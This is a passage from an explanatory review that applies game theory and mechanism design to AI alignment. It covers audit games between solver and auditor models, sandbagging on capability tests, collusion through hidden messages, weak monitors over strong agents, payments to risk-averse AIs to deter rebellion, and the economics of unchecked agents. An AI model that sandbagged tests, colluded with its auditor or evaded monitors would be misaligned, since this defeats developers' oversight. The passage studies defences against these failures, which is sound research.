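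Becker also treats the chance of detection as something the authorities choose. In practice, police officers detect crimes, and they have their own reasons for working hard or not. Tsebelis (1990) made the police a player in the game and concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, a harsher penalty does not affect crime in equilibrium.

### A solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of game to language models. One model, the solver, answers questions, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send an answer to a slower, more accurate procedure, such as a debate in front of a judge. Agarwal and colleagues say training gives a model an "incentive" to do something only if it makes that behaviour more likely, so they don't have to assume that the model thinks about its rewards.

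| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| $r_A$ | Solver's reward if an audit clears its answer, or if there is no audit | 1 |
| $r_M$ | Solver's reward if an audit finds its answer bad | −1 |
| $\Omega$ | Extra benefit to the solver from giving a bad answer | 0.5 |
| $r_{\text{catch}}$ | Auditor's reward for exposing a bad answer | 1 |
| $r_{\text{fp}}$ | Auditor's loss from auditing a good answer (a false positive) | 0.6 |
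| $r_{\text{audit}}$ | Auditor's cost for any audit | 0.2 |

The extra benefit, Ω, represents a temptation that ordinary training may have created. For example, if raters preferred a confident guess to an admission of ignorance, the solver will tend to guess. Let *q* be the share of answers that the auditor audits, and *p* the share that are good before any audit. The basic model assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, and that the auditor can't tell good answers from bad ones beforehand.

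A good answer always earns the solver $r_A$. A bad one earns it $r_A + \Omega - q(r_A - r_M)$ on average. The two are equal when

$$q = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

If audits are rarer than this, bad answers pay better. If they are more common, good answers do.

An audit earns the auditor $(1-p)\,r_{\text{catch}} - p\,r_{\text{fp}} - r_{\text{audit}}$ on average, which is zero when

$$p = \frac{r_{\text{catch}} - r_{\text{audit}}}{r_{\text{catch}} + r_{\text{fp}}}$$

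In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its behaviour alone. With these values, the only equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each player varies what it does and both equations hold. If the auditor never audited, the solver would always give bad answers. The auditor would then want to audit everything, the solver would switch to good answers, and the audits would become pointless. In the mixed equilibrium with the starting values, the auditor audits 25% of answers and 50% of answers are good.

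### Why a harsher penalty changes the wrong thing

Oddly, in the two equations, the solver's rewards determine how often the auditor audits, and the auditor's rewards determine how often the solver gives good answers.

| Change from the starting values | Audit rate | Good answers | Bad answers that escape audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Solver's penalty raised from −1 to −4 | 10% | 50% | 45% |
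| Temptation doubled to 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Audit cost cut to 0.04 | 25% | 60% | 30% |
| Reward for a catch doubled to 2 | 25% | 69% | 23% |

A harsher penalty deters the solver at first. With audits at 25%, a bad answer now loses the solver 1.25 on average and gains it 0.5, so it gives more good answers. But audits then find too few bad answers to be worthwhile, so the auditor cuts back. At an audit rate of 10%, the solver is indifferent again. The auditor is still indifferent only when half the answers are good, because its own rewards have not changed. The principal benefits from needing fewer audits, but more bad answers now get through.

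Lowering the cost of an audit improves the solver's answers because auditing stays worthwhile until a larger share of them are good. At a cost of 0.2, the auditor gains from auditing until half the answers are good, and at 0.04, until 60% are. Raising the reward for catching a bad answer has the same effect.

This result, sometimes called the paradox of penalties, is a theorem about equilibrium, and economists disagree about how much it explains. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, got the same result from two richer models, one of which gave the players more than two options. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls the result misleading, partly because the players' payoffs aren't independent. For instance, if a tax office keeps the fines it collects, a higher fine also makes audits more rewarding. Agarwal and colleagues note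 that in laboratory games with people, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts.

The paradox also depends on keeping the auditor's rewards fixed, but a developer who trains both models can change them. In theory, she can get almost any result she wants. If she removes the loss for false positives, deducts only 0.01 from the auditor's reward per audit and sets the solver's penalty at −49, the formulas give 99% good answers with only 1% of answers audited. However, the two models may never reach that equilibrium.

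### Why gradual learning misses the equilibrium

The formulas give the equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy, but they don't show that training reaches it. Suppose that each round of training changes the share of good answers by a quarter of the solver's average advantage from giving one, and changes the audit rate by a quarter of what the auditor earns from an audit. The models start with the original rewards, an audit rate of 25% and 60% good answers, slightly better than the equilibrium.

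Audits aren't worthwhile at this point, so the auditor cuts back, and after four rounds it audits only 12% of answers. The solver's answers then get worse, and by the eighth round only 30% are good. The auditor responds by auditing more, and by the fifteenth round 89% are good, after which the cycle starts again. Each swing is wider than the last. Smaller training steps make the swings grow more slowly but don't bring the models to the equilibrium.

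Real training is more complicated than this, but the problem is general. Agarwal and colleagues cite theorems showing that common learning methods can cycle in such games and don't reliably converge to a mixed equilibrium of this kind.

They therefore stop aiming for the equilibrium. The principal would most like a solver that gives good answers and an auditor that rarely has to intervene. This isn't an equilibrium, because the solver would start to drift towards bad answers. But the drift takes time, so a developer who keeps adjusting the rewards may be able to hold the models near that outcome.

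A program called a controller adjusts the rewards. It picks one of several sets, keeps it fixed while both models train, and then measures the results on fresh questions. It scores the results by the principal's own values, which are separate from the training rewards. In a small example in the paper, a good answer that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1 to the principal, a bad answer that the auditor catches is worth 0.5, and a bad answer that it misses is worth −1. The controller uses the score to choose the next set of rewards, mostly picking sets that have done well but sometimes trying others. If it switches too quickly, it will measure the effects of the previous set.

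In coding experiments, this produced fewer wrong answers than fixed rewards did. A more direct test of the theory would be to train the two models to a good outcome, freeze the rewards and see whether the outcome decays. The game also leaves out the work of verifying answers during training, which the method requires because the controller needs the number of answers that were really good.

### Committing to audits in advance

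The auditor in this game stops auditing whenever it no longer gains from doing so. A principal who could commit to an audit rate in advance would do much better. Suppose she commits to 26% with the starting values. The expected penalty for a bad answer is then 0.52, more than the 0.5 the solver gains from it, so a solver that responds to its incentives always gives good answers. Without commitment, the equilibrium audit rate is almost as high, but half the answers are bad.

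*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies this kind of commitment. One example is a benefits agency that pays applicants according to what they claim. The agency announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim, and applicants then decide whether to tell the truth. If several equilibria are possible, Das and colleagues assume that the applicants settle on the worst one for the agency.

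In their simplest example, half the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. An audit costs the agency 1, and the penalty for falsely claiming the higher payment is 4. An applicant entitled to 1 gets 1 by telling the truth and $2 - 4q$ on average by lying, where *q* is the chance that the agency audits a high claim, so he tells the truth if *q* is above a quarter. At exactly a quarter he is indifferent, and if everyone in his position lies, the agency's net gain is 0.25 per applicant. Just above a quarter, everyone tells the truth and the net gain is nearly 1.875.

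Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. Das and colleagues prove that, when the principal chooses her audit policy in advance, a higher penalty or a cheaper audit can never make her worse off. If the penalty doubles, she can halve the audit rate, deter people just as well and save money. With a penalty of −4, an audit rate of 11% is enough to make all the solver's answers good. Becker's advice works again because the audit rate no longer depends on whether an auditor finds auditing worthwhile.

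The best policy doesn't always get everyone to report truthfully. In some of the examples that Das and colleagues compute, audits are expensive and most applicants are entitled to the highest payment, so the agency does best to let everyone claim it.

A fixed audit budget creates another difficulty, because each high claim is less likely to be audited when more people make one. Suppose 1,000 people apply in the two-payment example and the agency can afford 200 audits. If everyone is honest, there are 500 high claims, and a lone liar faces a 40% chance of an audit, which is enough to deter lying. If everyone claims the higher payment, the chance falls to 20%, and lying is profitable. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the agency needs more than 250 audits to rule out the second. Copies of a single AI model may be especially likely to reach the second equilibrium, since a training update changes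 all of them at once.

Das and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the agency gains nothing by changing its audit rates in response to the claims it receives. This result is compatible with the case for adjusting rewards during training, because the applicants work out their best response immediately, whereas the solver and the auditor learn slowly.

For the same reason, a developer should be careful about using the exact threshold. At an audit rate of 26%, a bad answer is only 0.02 worse for the solver than a good one. A perfectly rational applicant would notice that difference, but a model might not learn it from noisy training. At 40% the difference is 0.3. The theorems also assume that audits always detect a lie. Das and colleagues leave imperfect audits to future work.

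Keeping the commitment to audit may also be hard, because once every answer is good, audits cost money without turning up any bad answers. A developer can write a random audit rate into her software, which is probably easier than getting a police force to keep patrolling quiet streets, but she can also delete it when money is short.

### An auditor that stays silent

Economists have long worried that inspectors will collude with the people they inspect. In the solver-auditor game, if the auditor never intervenes, the solver earns 1.5 from a bad answer and the auditor earns nothing. Together they earn more than the 1 they would get from a good answer and no audit. An auditor acting for itself would break this arrangement, because auditing a solver that always gives bad answers would earn it 0.8 each time. But the two models may be copies of each other, and Agarwal and colleagues cite research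 in which language models colluded through hidden messages. An auditor might also stay silent simply because it shares the solver's blind spots.

Their remedy is to add random reviews that the auditor doesn't control. The auditor reads every answer and flags the ones it thinks are wrong. A judge (a person or a trusted procedure) reviews every flagged answer and a random share of the rest. Neither model knows which unflagged answers the judge will review. If the judge finds a bad answer that the auditor let through, both models can lose reward. In 2012, the economist David Rahman proposed a similar way to keep human monitors honest, in which the principal occasionally arranges a violation to see whether the monitor reports it.

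Random review guarantees a minimum chance of detection, but that minimum may be too low to deter the solver. Suppose the auditor never flags an answer and the judge reviews 5% of them. With a temptation of 0.5, the solver's reward for a cleared answer must exceed its reward for a condemned one by more than 10. If a cleared answer earns 1, the penalty must therefore be harsher than −9, which is the same problem with rare penalties that arises in Becker's model.

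The principal can also use the reviews to estimate *p*, even if the auditor is useless. Suppose the auditor leaves 900 answers unflagged, the judge reviews 45 of them, and 9 turn out to be bad. Each reviewed answer stands for 20, so about 180 of the 900 are probably bad. This rough estimate becomes less precise as the judge reviews a smaller share of the answers.

### Who decides whether an answer was good?

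Every version of this game needs a person or procedure to judge the answers that the auditor questions. In an online discussion of the work, one critic objected that alignment already has many methods that do well if a reliable procedure, even a moderately expensive one, can settle disputed answers. The hard cases are those without such a procedure.

A co-author replied that alignment is a more general problem than judging an individual's moral character, and that moral character is itself a product of social pressure and evolution. The critic answered that this didn't address the assumption. If there is a trustworthy procedure, developers only have to train models to do well by it. Without one, they want models to behave well where nobody can check, so they have to care about how a model's training carries over to new situations, which is close to asking about its character.

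Agarwal and colleagues relax the assumption by allowing errors in the verdicts, requiring only that the procedure condemn bad answers more often than good ones. An audit then deters the solver less, because it misses some bad answers and condemns some good ones. Suppose the judge condemns 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones. The solver's expected loss from cheating falls to 60% of what it was, so the audit rate that leaves it indifferent rises from 25% to about 42%. If the judge condemns 55% of bad answers and 35% of good ones, the required rate is 125%, which is impossible. A harsher penalty could bring the rate below 100%, but the solver would also receive that penalty for many of its good answers.

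Errors also affect the auditor. If the judge condemns a fifth of good answers, an auditor that earns enough per condemnation will audit everything, even when every answer is good. With the starting costs, this happens once the reward for a condemnation exceeds 3.4. The solver then has good reason to behave, but the principal pays for many pointless audits.

These calculations treat the judge's error rates as fixed, though Agarwal and colleagues point out that they can change as the models adapt. The judge's verdict can become another proxy, like any other check that a model trains against. The critic is therefore right about the limits of the scheme, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't solve the problem of getting reliable supervision. Audits and penalties can reduce how often the principal has to pay *c* to find out whether an answer is good, but they can't help her if she has no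 way to find out.

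## Theory: mechanisms for agents with unknown aims and abilities

An agent may know whether its answer is good even when the principal cannot check it. It may also know things about itself that the principal would like to know, such as its abilities and aims. Mechanism designers' main tool for getting an agent to reveal such information is the revelation principle, a theorem from the 1970s.

### Why honest reports are enough

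Suppose two people submit sealed bids for a painting, and the higher bidder wins and pays what she bid. Each knows her own value for the painting, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If one bids half her value, the other does best to bid half of hers too, so a bidder who values the painting at 80 bids 40.

Suppose the auction house instead asks each bidder for her value and promises to bid half that amount for her. A bidder with a value of 80 could report 60, for a bid of 30. But she could have bid 30 in the original auction, and it wasn't her best choice there. She therefore reports 80, and the same person wins at the same price.

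The revelation principle generalises this. If people reach an outcome by bluffing or shading their bids, a designer can reach the same outcome with rules that make honesty their best choice, because she can build the same adjustments into the rules. She therefore needs to consider only rules of this kind, and if none of them produces the outcome she wants, no other rules will.

The auction house still has to give up some revenue to get honest reports. The winner values the painting at 80 but pays 40, and the difference is her agency rent. The auction house also has to keep to the pricing rule it promised. If she expected it to charge her 79 after she reported a value of 80, she would not report 80.

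### Agents that can hide what they can do

In standard mechanism design, the designer carries out the decision, as when an auction house hands over a painting, but an AI agent usually carries out the decision itself. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the theory to agents that act as well as report, and whose preferences and capabilities the designer doesn't know. The agent only needs to behave consistently, as if it had preferences.

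A mechanism must deter the agent from lying, from disobeying, and from combining the two. Suppose a developer denies network access to models that pass a hacking test and lets models that fail it use the network for backups. A capable model can't attack anything if it passes the test, and it gains nothing if it fails on purpose but only makes backups. It gains only if it fails on purpose and then uses the network to attack.

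A report here can be a test score, a proposed action, an interview or a record of behaviour during a trial period. The central assumption is that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one, just as a strong programmer can deliberately fail a test that a weak one can't pass. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle still holds under this assumption. If some set of rules can produce an outcome, the designer can also produce it with rules under which every agent reports honestly and does what she recommends.

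The assumption is reasonable for abilities but not for aims, because a model with bad aims may know which answers an alignment test rewards. A model can also misreport without planning to. As Bergemann and colleagues note, training away the misconduct that developers detect tends to leave the kind they miss.

### When failing a test pays

Sandbagging means deliberately failing a test. Bergemann and colleagues study it in a model where the agent observes the right action and the principal doesn't. The principal's loss is the square of the gap between the agent's action and the right one, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

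Suppose a purchasing agent fills orders, and the right amount to spend on each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. An unbiased agent wants to spend exactly that amount, and a biased one wants to spend 4 more. Strong agents can handle orders up to 10, and weak ones only up to 9. The principal can only set a spending cap. A lower cap limits overspending but leaves too little for large orders. For a known bias, the best cap is 10 minus the bias.

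Suppose three quarters of the agents are unbiased. If the principal has to set one cap for all of them, the best cap is 8, and her average loss is 2.40. She could instead test each agent's strength and set its cap based on the result.

| Average loss | Strong agents are unbiased, weak ones biased | Strong agents are biased, weak ones unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| She knows every agent's type | 1.87 | 1.89 |
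| One cap of 8 for all | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Each score gets the cap that suits an honest scorer | 1.87 | 2.57 |

If the strong agents are unbiased, the principal gives them a cap of 10 and the weak ones a cap of 6. A strong agent gains nothing by failing the test on purpose, and a weak one would like a higher cap but can't pass, so the principal does as well as she would with full knowledge.

If the strong agents are biased, the principal would like to give them a cap of 6 and the weak ones a cap of 9. But a strong agent can then fail the test on purpose to get the cap of 9. To prevent this, she must give high scorers a cap at least as loose as the one for low scorers, which is the opposite of what she wants. Her best option is to give everyone the same cap, so the test doesn't help her.

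Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If bias first rises with ability and then falls, they recommend one cap for the middle range and a looser one for the most capable agents.

These results all assume that the designer knows how bias varies with ability. In the favourable case, she can infer alignment from a strength test only because she already knows that strong agents are unbiased. Nobody knows this about AI systems, so the result is a theoretical benchmark.

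The unfavourable result is more useful in practice. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that require stronger safeguards for models that show more dangerous capabilities. Under such a policy, a capable model may get more freedom by failing a test. A developer can look for tests that create this incentive without knowing the model's bias, then try to make them harder to fail on purpose. For example, researchers have tried to bring out hidden abilities by adding noise to a model.

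The test is useless in the unfavourable case partly because the principal can offer only permissions, though the general framework also allows rewards. A strong, biased agent's own average loss is 17.1 under a cap of 6 and 4.2 under a cap of 9, so a reward worth 13 to it would make it pass the test and accept the lower cap. Weak agents couldn't claim the reward because they can't pass the test. If providing the reward didn't add to the principal's loss, that loss would fall to 1.89, the same as with full knowledge. She would need to find something the agent values this much and trusts her to deliver.

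### Alignment and interpretability

Now suppose every agent can spend any amount, and the principal is uncertain only about its bias. Bergemann and colleagues compare training methods by the average bias they produce, $\bar b$, and by its variance, $\sigma^2$. They call a low variance "interpretability". With amounts from 0 to 10, and as long as no agent's bias exceeds the cap, the best cap is

$$10 - \sqrt{\bar b^2 + \sigma^2}$$

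One training method might always produce a bias of 2, while another might produce a bias of 4 a quarter of the time and no bias otherwise. The best cap is 8 for both. Bergemann and colleagues therefore call alignment and interpretability substitutes in setting the cap, because the principal can loosen it if either alignment lowers the average bias or interpretability lowers the variance.

The two are complements, meaning each is worth more when there is more of the other. The table compares methods with a constant bias to methods whose bias is equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below the average.

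| Average bias | Loss with variation | Loss without variation | Gain from removing variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.492 | 5.400 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 1.545 | 0.867 | 0.678 |

Without a cap, removing the variation would save exactly 1 in both rows. With a cap, it saves much less when the average bias is high, because the cap is then tight and leaves the agent little freedom to misuse.

At an average bias of 4, variation even helps the principal, reducing her loss from 7.47 to 7.26, because the less biased agents become more useful and the cap limits the harm from the others. This calculation compares a method that always produces a bias of 4 with one that produces 3 or 5. Interpretability research could still help, because a researcher who examined a finished model and learned whether its bias was 3 or 5 could set the cap to match, reducing the average loss further, to 6.87.

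These numbers depend on the squared loss and on symmetric variation, so a laboratory can't use them to decide how to divide its budget. The reason for the complementarity is more general. Understanding a model is worth more if the principal is willing to give it some freedom, and she will give more freedom to a better-aligned model.

### Scoring agents against each other

With several agents, the principal can use what one reports to judge another. Suppose two agents review a piece of software that is safe half the time. If it is safe, neither finds a flaw. If it isn't, exactly one of them does. Both want to release it regardless, and the principal wants to release it only if it is safe. She scores each report against the other one:

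| Agent's report | Other agent reports no flaw | Other agent reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Flaw | 1 | −1 |

An agent that found a flaw knows that the other found none, so it expects a reward of 1 for reporting the flaw and 7/9 for hiding it. An agent that found no flaw thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the other found none either, so it expects 5/9 for reporting that it found none and 1/3 for falsely reporting a flaw. The principal also deducts whatever each agent gains from a release, and sets a penalty large enough to deter agents from ignoring her decision. If each agent expects the other to be honest, its best choice is then to be honest too, and only safe software is released.

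Bergemann and colleagues prove that scores like these can produce any outcome within the agents' abilities. The theorem requires that agents of different types hold different beliefs about the other agents, and that the designer know those beliefs. Rewards must also be free and unlimited, so that the designer can multiply the scores until honesty outweighs every other motive.

Both requirements are hard to meet. If a loyal model and a disloyal one hold the same beliefs about the other reviewer, they expect the same score from any given report, so the scores can't distinguish them. The theorem guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. In the software example, another equilibrium is for one agent to always report a flaw and the other never to report one, and nothing is ever released.

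The general theorem is therefore a benchmark, but a less ambitious form of peer scoring may be practical. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments by Qiu and colleagues, who used an expert model's predictions in place of known beliefs. In them, training on peer scores recovered most of the accuracy that deceptive fine-tuning had removed.

The principal can also make each agent's reward depend on the other's action. Suppose two purchasing agents each choose an amount to spend, and the principal wants both amounts to be right. One agent wants to spend 3 too much and the other 3 too little. The principal reduces each agent's reward by 4.5 times the square of the difference between their amounts. In equilibrium, one spends 0.3 too much and the other 0.3 too little, and the principal's total loss falls from 18 to 0.18. A larger penalty would reduce both errors further.

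This works because the biases are opposite, so as the agents move closer to each other, they also move closer to the right amount. If both wanted to spend 3 too much, they would already agree, and the penalty would change nothing. Bergemann and colleagues prove a more general version in which the biases can differ in size, but they must always be in opposite directions, and the designer must know a formula for calculating one from the other. Two copies of the same model would probably share a bias, so a developer who rewards agreement should first check that the agents have different biases.

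### A weak monitor over a strong agent

A developer may also control a strong model with a weaker one that she trusts more. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the weaker model can observe how biased the strong one is, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but not which action is right. The weaker model may also be biased.

Suppose the monitor wants to spend 1 too much, and the strong agent is either unbiased or wants to spend 3 too much. The principal can let the monitor approve or reject the agent (with spending fixed at 5 after a rejection), set spending limits, or choose the agent's rewards. Her average losses under each option are as follows.

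| Monitor's power | Strong agent is unbiased | Strong agent is biased by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 9 |
| Set limits | 0.27 | 6.33 |
| Choose rewards | 1 | 1 |

A monitor that chooses the rewards makes the agent spend exactly what the monitor wants, which is always 1 too much. A monitor with less power does less damage to a good agent but has less control over a bad one. The principal should let the monitor choose the rewards if the chance of a biased agent is above about 12%, and only approve or reject if the chance is below about 9%. Between those values, she should let it set limits. The exact percentages have no practical meaning, but the comparison shows that a monitor should get more power only if the agent's likely faults are worse than the monitor's own.

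Bergemann and colleagues also construct a menu of reward schedules that reduces the principal's loss to zero, even if she knows only a limit on the monitor's bias. Each schedule cancels one bias in the strong agent. If the monitor picks a schedule that doesn't match the agent's bias, the agent will sometimes prefer an absurd amount, such as 16 or −6. The monitor dislikes this more than it likes slight overspending, so it picks the matching schedule.

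This requires the monitor to measure the agent's bias perfectly. If an honest, unbiased monitor underestimates the bias by 1, the agent spends 16 on a tenth of the orders, and the principal loses about 5.1. With simple rewards and no absurd options, she would lose 1 from the same mistake. The menu shows that a perfect outcome is possible in theory even with a biased monitor, but it would be dangerous to use with a real monitor.

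### When the agent is wrong about the world

An agent responds to the reward it expects. In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) study contracts where the principal knows the true odds of each action's outcomes but the agent is mistaken about them.

The gold miner in the earlier example needs a bonus of 90 to work hard, which costs the owner 60 on average because hard work leads to a find two times in three. If he thinks hard work raises his chance of a find from one in three to only one in two, he needs a bonus of 180, and her average cost doubles to 120. If he thinks hard work always succeeds, a bonus of 45 is enough, and her average cost falls to 30, which only just covers his effort.

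Yılmaz and colleagues extend this to a series of decisions. At each step, they find the contract that gets the agent, given its own beliefs, to choose the intended action at the lowest average cost under the true odds. In 20 small random simulations, the principal promised more on average to a mistaken agent than to one that shared her beliefs, but actually paid it less. The mistaken agent also received less than it expected, probably because the cheapest contract promises large payments for outcomes that the agent wrongly thinks are likely.

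The principal needs to know both the agent's beliefs and the true odds. When she doesn't know the beliefs, Yılmaz and colleagues assume she has a list of possible ones, which she narrows down by watching what the agent does. A developer might have such a list for a simple system, but she may understand the world less well than a very capable one does. The model also assumes that the agent never learns from its disappointments, so the developer's advantage might not last with a system that does.

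An incentive has to work given what the agent believes. If auditing 26% of answers is just enough to deter a model from cheating, it won't deter a model that estimates the rate at 10%.

### Paying agents that dislike risk

A promised reward is also worth little to an agent that doubts it will arrive. This makes it harder to pay AI systems to reveal their aims or abilities, because an agent that might gain a great deal by rebelling could demand an enormous payment. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes training AI systems to be so risk-averse that small payments are enough.

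Suppose a misaligned AI thinks that a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it all the resources in the universe, and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it cares only about its average gain, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought suggests training AI systems to choose as if the value of wealth *w*, in dollars, were

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

This value never exceeds 1, so a rebellion with a 50% chance of success is worth at most 0.5. A payment of $394 is worth about 0.98. Even if the AI thinks people are only 51% likely to pay, the offer is worth slightly more than 0.5, and the AI cooperates. Spread over time at a 10% discount rate, the payment comes to about 10 cents a day.

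The same calculation applies to sandbagging. Suppose completing a piece of safety research would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. An AI that cared only about its average payoff would want almost 2% of the universe for the work. The risk-averse AI would do it for about $2, if it trusted the offer.

The result depends on the AI thinking that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. If it puts the chance of payment at 80%, about $98 is enough, but at 49% no sum is. Forethought accepts that payments would not restrain an AI that was almost certain to win, and hopes to make deals with earlier systems that are less sure of winning.

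The degree of risk aversion can vary widely. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the necessary payment is about $3.94 million, which might still be affordable for very valuable work. But an AI that is too risk-averse might steal $10 with near certainty rather than wait for a larger payment that it might not get.

As in the auction, it matters whether the AI can trust the developer's promises. An AI that reveals bad aims gives its developer a reason to retrain it, and she controls most of what it can learn about whether she keeps her word. Developers and users may also make fake offers as tests. Forethought suggests building a record of real payments, keeping a channel free of fake offers, and setting up trusts with a legal duty to pay. Promises of small payments are also easier to trust because people can easily afford to keep them.

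An AI with this utility function would also turn down a nearly certain fortune to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of ending up $2,000 in debt. If it were equally risk-averse about human welfare, it might refuse useful instructions that carried a tiny risk of disaster. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare. The proposal also assumes that money helps with whatever the AI wants. That may be true of most goals, but an AI that wanted to avoid retraining couldn't buy much protection with $394.

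Current models are far from this target. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, the figure rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. An AI with Forethought's example function would give up almost all of the expected value, accepting a guaranteed $70 instead of a coin flip for $20 million.

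Training can bring models closer to the intended risk aversion. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave four open models, of 9 to 31 billion parameters, a written description of a risk-averse character and trained them to act as if that description were always in their instructions. They then tested the models on questions in a different form, for example with the choice placed inside a longer task. The best versions of the two Qwen models chose as intended in 90% and 95% of cases on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on the original form of the test. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

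The training also made all four models prefer immediate rewards more strongly, and it made the larger Gemma model too cautious on every question that tested for the right degree of risk aversion. Dhoot and colleagues used hypothetical payments in their main test, so a model lost nothing by choosing the cautious answer. Forethought suggests training with real payments on prizes below $1,000, then testing on prizes of up to $100,000. Even a good result would leave a large gap between the tested prizes and a real opportunity to take over, which nobody can safely test.

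## Theory: markets in which firms deploy unchecked agents

In most of the examples so far, the principal bears the whole loss from a bad output, but a firm often bears only part of it. If a firm releases faulty software, its customers may lose data and strangers on the same network may lose more, while the firm bears only legal damages and any business lost through harm to its reputation. The rest is an externality, a loss that falls on people other than the decision-maker.

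### When skipping the check pays

Suppose, as before, that a good output earns the firm 100, a bad one causes a loss of 400, 70% of high-scoring outputs are good, and a check costs 50. The firm bears 100 of the loss and other people bear 300. The average payoffs per output are then as follows.

| | Firm | Other people | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use unchecked | 40 | −90 | −50 |
| Check first | 20 | 0 | 20 |
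| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The firm earns more by skipping the check, even if it knows exactly how reliable the agent is. Alignment fails here even though a check costs 50 and is worth up to 70 to society, because the firm pays the full cost and most of the benefit goes to other people.

Competition can make checking unprofitable. If rivals that skip their checks push the price down by 30, they still earn 10 per output, while a firm that checks loses 1 per output.

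### Unverified work across the economy

Catalini and colleagues build their account of the AI economy around this externality. They call it a "Trojan Horse" because the bad work looks like good work when it arrives. It passes tests, meets targets and brings in revenue, and the harm appears later. One of their examples is a tutoring program that keeps pupils satisfied by giving them the answers. In their model, the volume of harmful work is

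$$X_A = (1-\tau)(1-s_v)L_a$$

where $L_a$ is the amount of work that agents do, $s_v$ is the share of it that people can afford to verify, and *τ* is how well aligned the agents are, from 0 to 1. Suppose agents do 1,000 units of work, people verify 600 of them, and alignment is 0.8. The harmful volume is 80. If firms double the agents' work and people still verify only 600 units, it rises to 280.

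The model subtracts this volume from what the economy can consume or invest. Measured output can therefore grow while people get poorer, an outcome that Catalini and colleagues call the Hollow Economy. The subtraction assumes that each unit of $X_A$, which is a quantity of agents' work, uses up one unit of output. Their core model also takes the verification budget as given, so it doesn't derive how much checking firms would choose. The claim that firms check too little rests on the same reasoning as the one-firm example, applied to a whole economy.

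The historical precedents cited are mixed. In 2021 the property company Zillow closed its home-buying business after its pricing algorithm led it to overpay for houses, but most of that loss fell on Zillow itself. The Texas power failure of the same year is closer to an externality, because the electricity market had underpriced reliability and households went without power.

The "missing junior loop", in which beginners lose the routine work that trains them, is also partly an externality. A firm has little reason to preserve that work, because it pays for the training and any other firm can then hire the trained expert. In the earlier example, ordinary work fell from 0.5 to 0.1 of people's time, so they would have to raise simulated practice from 0.1 to 0.5 to keep their experience at its old level.

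Catalini and colleagues add a second pressure, the "Codifier's Curse". When experts correct an agent's work, their corrections become training data that helps to automate their own jobs. Suppose each of ten experts can sell corrections for 50, and automation will cost each of them 200 in future earnings. If one expert's corrections are enough to automate the work, refusing to sell protects nobody unless all ten refuse. So each sells, and each ends up 150 worse off. The principal may gain, because checks cost her less once a machine can run them. But she is at risk in cases the corrections don't cover, if nobody is left who can judge them.

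### Making firms pay for the loss

The remedy closest to the one-firm example is liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm its agents cause. If a check costs 50, the firm in the example checks when its share of the loss exceeds 167. If a check costs 80, withholding the output is best for society, but the firm does so only if its share exceeds 233. A share large enough to produce the right decision in one case can be too small in another, so the firm decides correctly in every case only if it bears the full loss.

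Catalini and colleagues prove that a larger verification budget increases the share of work that people verify, which follows almost directly from the definitions. They also argue that liability would enlarge the budget, but this depends on whether courts can trace the harm to the firm and whether the firm can pay. A company with assets of 100 can lose at most 100, however large its liability, and it may have closed by the time the harm appears.

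Catalini and colleagues therefore propose that firms running highly autonomous agents be required to post financial guarantees in proportion to the possible harm, through compulsory insurance or capital requirements like those for banks. Insurance works if the insurer can tell which firms check their agents' output. Suppose the firm must insure the 300 loss that falls on other people, and ignore the insurer's own costs. An insurer that can observe the checks charges 90 per unchecked output and nothing per checked output, so the firm checks and earns 20. An insurer that can't observe them has to charge everyone 90. The firm then loses 50 per output if it skips the check and 70 if it checks, so it stops using an agent that would have been worth 20 per output with checks. This is another case of moral hazard, here between the insurer and the firm, and it is a good reason for the auditable records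 and standard incident reports that Catalini and colleagues want regulators to require.

Better records can't solve the problem of many firms suffering losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing a million. If the failures are independent, claims average 10 million a year and almost never exceed 20 million. If all the firms run the same model and fail together, claims are zero in 99 years out of 100 and a billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Catalini and colleagues accept that private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic effects of very capable AI.

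They also suggest legal safe harbours for systems that are easier to oversee, such as those with independent audits and ways to undo mistakes. This would reward firms for making checks cheaper, but it would also turn the audit into another proxy, because a firm with legal protection has more reason to satisfy the auditor than to prevent the loss.

### Paying for checks in common

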